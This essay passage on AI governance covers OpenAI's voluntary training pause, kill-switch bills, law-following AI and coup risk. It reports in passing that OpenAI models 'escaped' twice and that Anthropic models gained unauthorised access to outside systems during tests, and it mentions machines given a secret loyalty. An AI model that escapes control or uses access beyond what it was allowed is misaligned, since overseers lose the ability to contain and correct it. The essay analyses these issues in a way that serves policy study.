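OpenAI has not quantified what it lost by pausing in September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They presumably meant that rivals kept training during the eleven days when OpenAI did not.

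OpenAI itself decided to pause, wrote the conditions for restarting and judged when it had met them. In its safety policy, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model that reaches the most dangerous level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) calls this policy a voluntary commitment, although European law requires leading developers to adopt such a policy. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it.

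The pause is evidence against the idea that a company will always skip an expensive precaution unless it is forced to take it. But OpenAI had other reasons to stop. It had just had its second embarrassing escape in three months, members of Congress were proposing laws on shutting down AI systems, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company with a less visible problem might not have paused.

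Its closest rival, Anthropic, did not pause in August. Anthropic published a 186-page risk report arguing that it had no need to slow down as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, but only after someone accidentally gave them internet access. Whether or not Anthropic was right about its safeguards, a company that pauses alone falls behind, like the company in the earlier example that goes back to safety testing while its rival skips it. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed the possibility of a voluntary pause alongside rival companies, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement might be difficult.

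The law can give companies a steadier reason to pay for safeguards. US law caps a cardholder's losses from credit card fraud at $50, which leaves banks to cover most of the losses. Anderljung and Hazell write that this encourages banks to invest in security. If a reasonable developer would have closed OpenAI's September gap, the harm belongs in the grid's unintended and profitable cell, where liability is the suggested response. A court could have given the company a reason to find the gap, but it would still have needed engineers to close it.

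### Who holds the switch

Several politicians want a guaranteed way to shut down dangerous AI, but they disagree about who should control the switch. One bill Stan describes, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the US homeland security secretary order a dangerous system slowed or shut down. Another, the AI Emergency Button Act, would leave that power with AI companies. A company might wait too long because stopping is expensive, while a government might use the switch against a company that had merely annoyed it.

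The same problem affects every method of making AI obey. A perfectly obedient system won't seize power for itself, but it will help its operator do so. Unreliable systems offer some protection against a dictator, because he can't trust an army of robots that might turn on him. Suppose better training cut the chance of an AI takeover from 5% to 1% but raised the chance of a successful coup from 1% to 4%. The combined chance would fall only from about 6% to 5%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but this trade-off is why people who agree that obedience prevents AI takeovers can still disagree about whether it makes the world safer.

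This objection is much weaker if the system will refuse some orders. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes roles, such as government, should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse orders that violate core parts of constitutional or criminal law. Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few laws into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because current models can already read laws and reason about them in ordinary language.

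People have stopped such orders before by refusing to carry them out. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out. The soldiers mostly held back, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law. Robots that obeyed every order might have cleared the chamber before the vote, while robots designed to follow the law should have refused. But to refuse, they would have had to decide that night whether the president was breaking the law, and the Constitutional Court took until April 2025 to rule that he had.

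### Whose law?

A ruler can also change the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The act got the two-thirds majority it needed, but the government had kept the Communist deputies out, many of them by arrest, and stormtroopers stood in the building during the vote. A machine that checked only the vote count would have accepted the result and obeyed whatever the cabinet decreed. It might have refused if someone had trained it to check how the government got those votes.

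In practice, the developer would choose which laws a model follows and whose interpretation counts when a president and a court disagree. A model sold in many countries would also need a rule for bad laws. If it followed local law everywhere, it would help a dictatorship catch dissidents and refuse to help the dissidents escape. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid some of these problems by limiting the strict duty to core laws, but lawmakers or developers would still have to decide which laws are core.

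Anthropic's published constitution for Claude (2026), which describes how the company wants the model to behave, uses a broader standard. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable, and whether the action is open or secret. This standard might cover a coup by decree that a narrow reading of the law would miss. It also leaves more to the model's judgement, and the private company that wrote it can change it. The constitution doesn't cover some models that Anthropic trains for specialised uses.

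Refusal has limits under either standard. It can't stop a politician who lawfully weakens the courts over ten years. It also doesn't help if someone has given the machines a secret loyalty. And the people most likely to order a coup have the least reason to buy machines that would refuse, so legislators would have to require such machines while they still had the power.

### When every system obeys

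Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its users want would not be enough to keep people in control. Suppose the ten firms in the earlier example all use software that is perfectly obedient, honest and lawful. The firms would still all automate and end up worse off, and a safeguard would have nothing to block because no system had misbehaved.

Davidson replies that aligned systems would warn people about what was coming. A warning would help people who had failed to see the danger, but each of the ten firms would automate even with full warning. If the firms agreed not to automate, technical control could at best help them check that everyone kept the agreement.

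Altman and Brockman proposed an agreement of this kind in November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to accept shared limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed people, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. To measure progress, they suggest *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. But as Constantin points out, they do not propose where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Without a penalty, that company would gain an advantage over those that kept to the agreement, as the first firm to automate does over its competitors.
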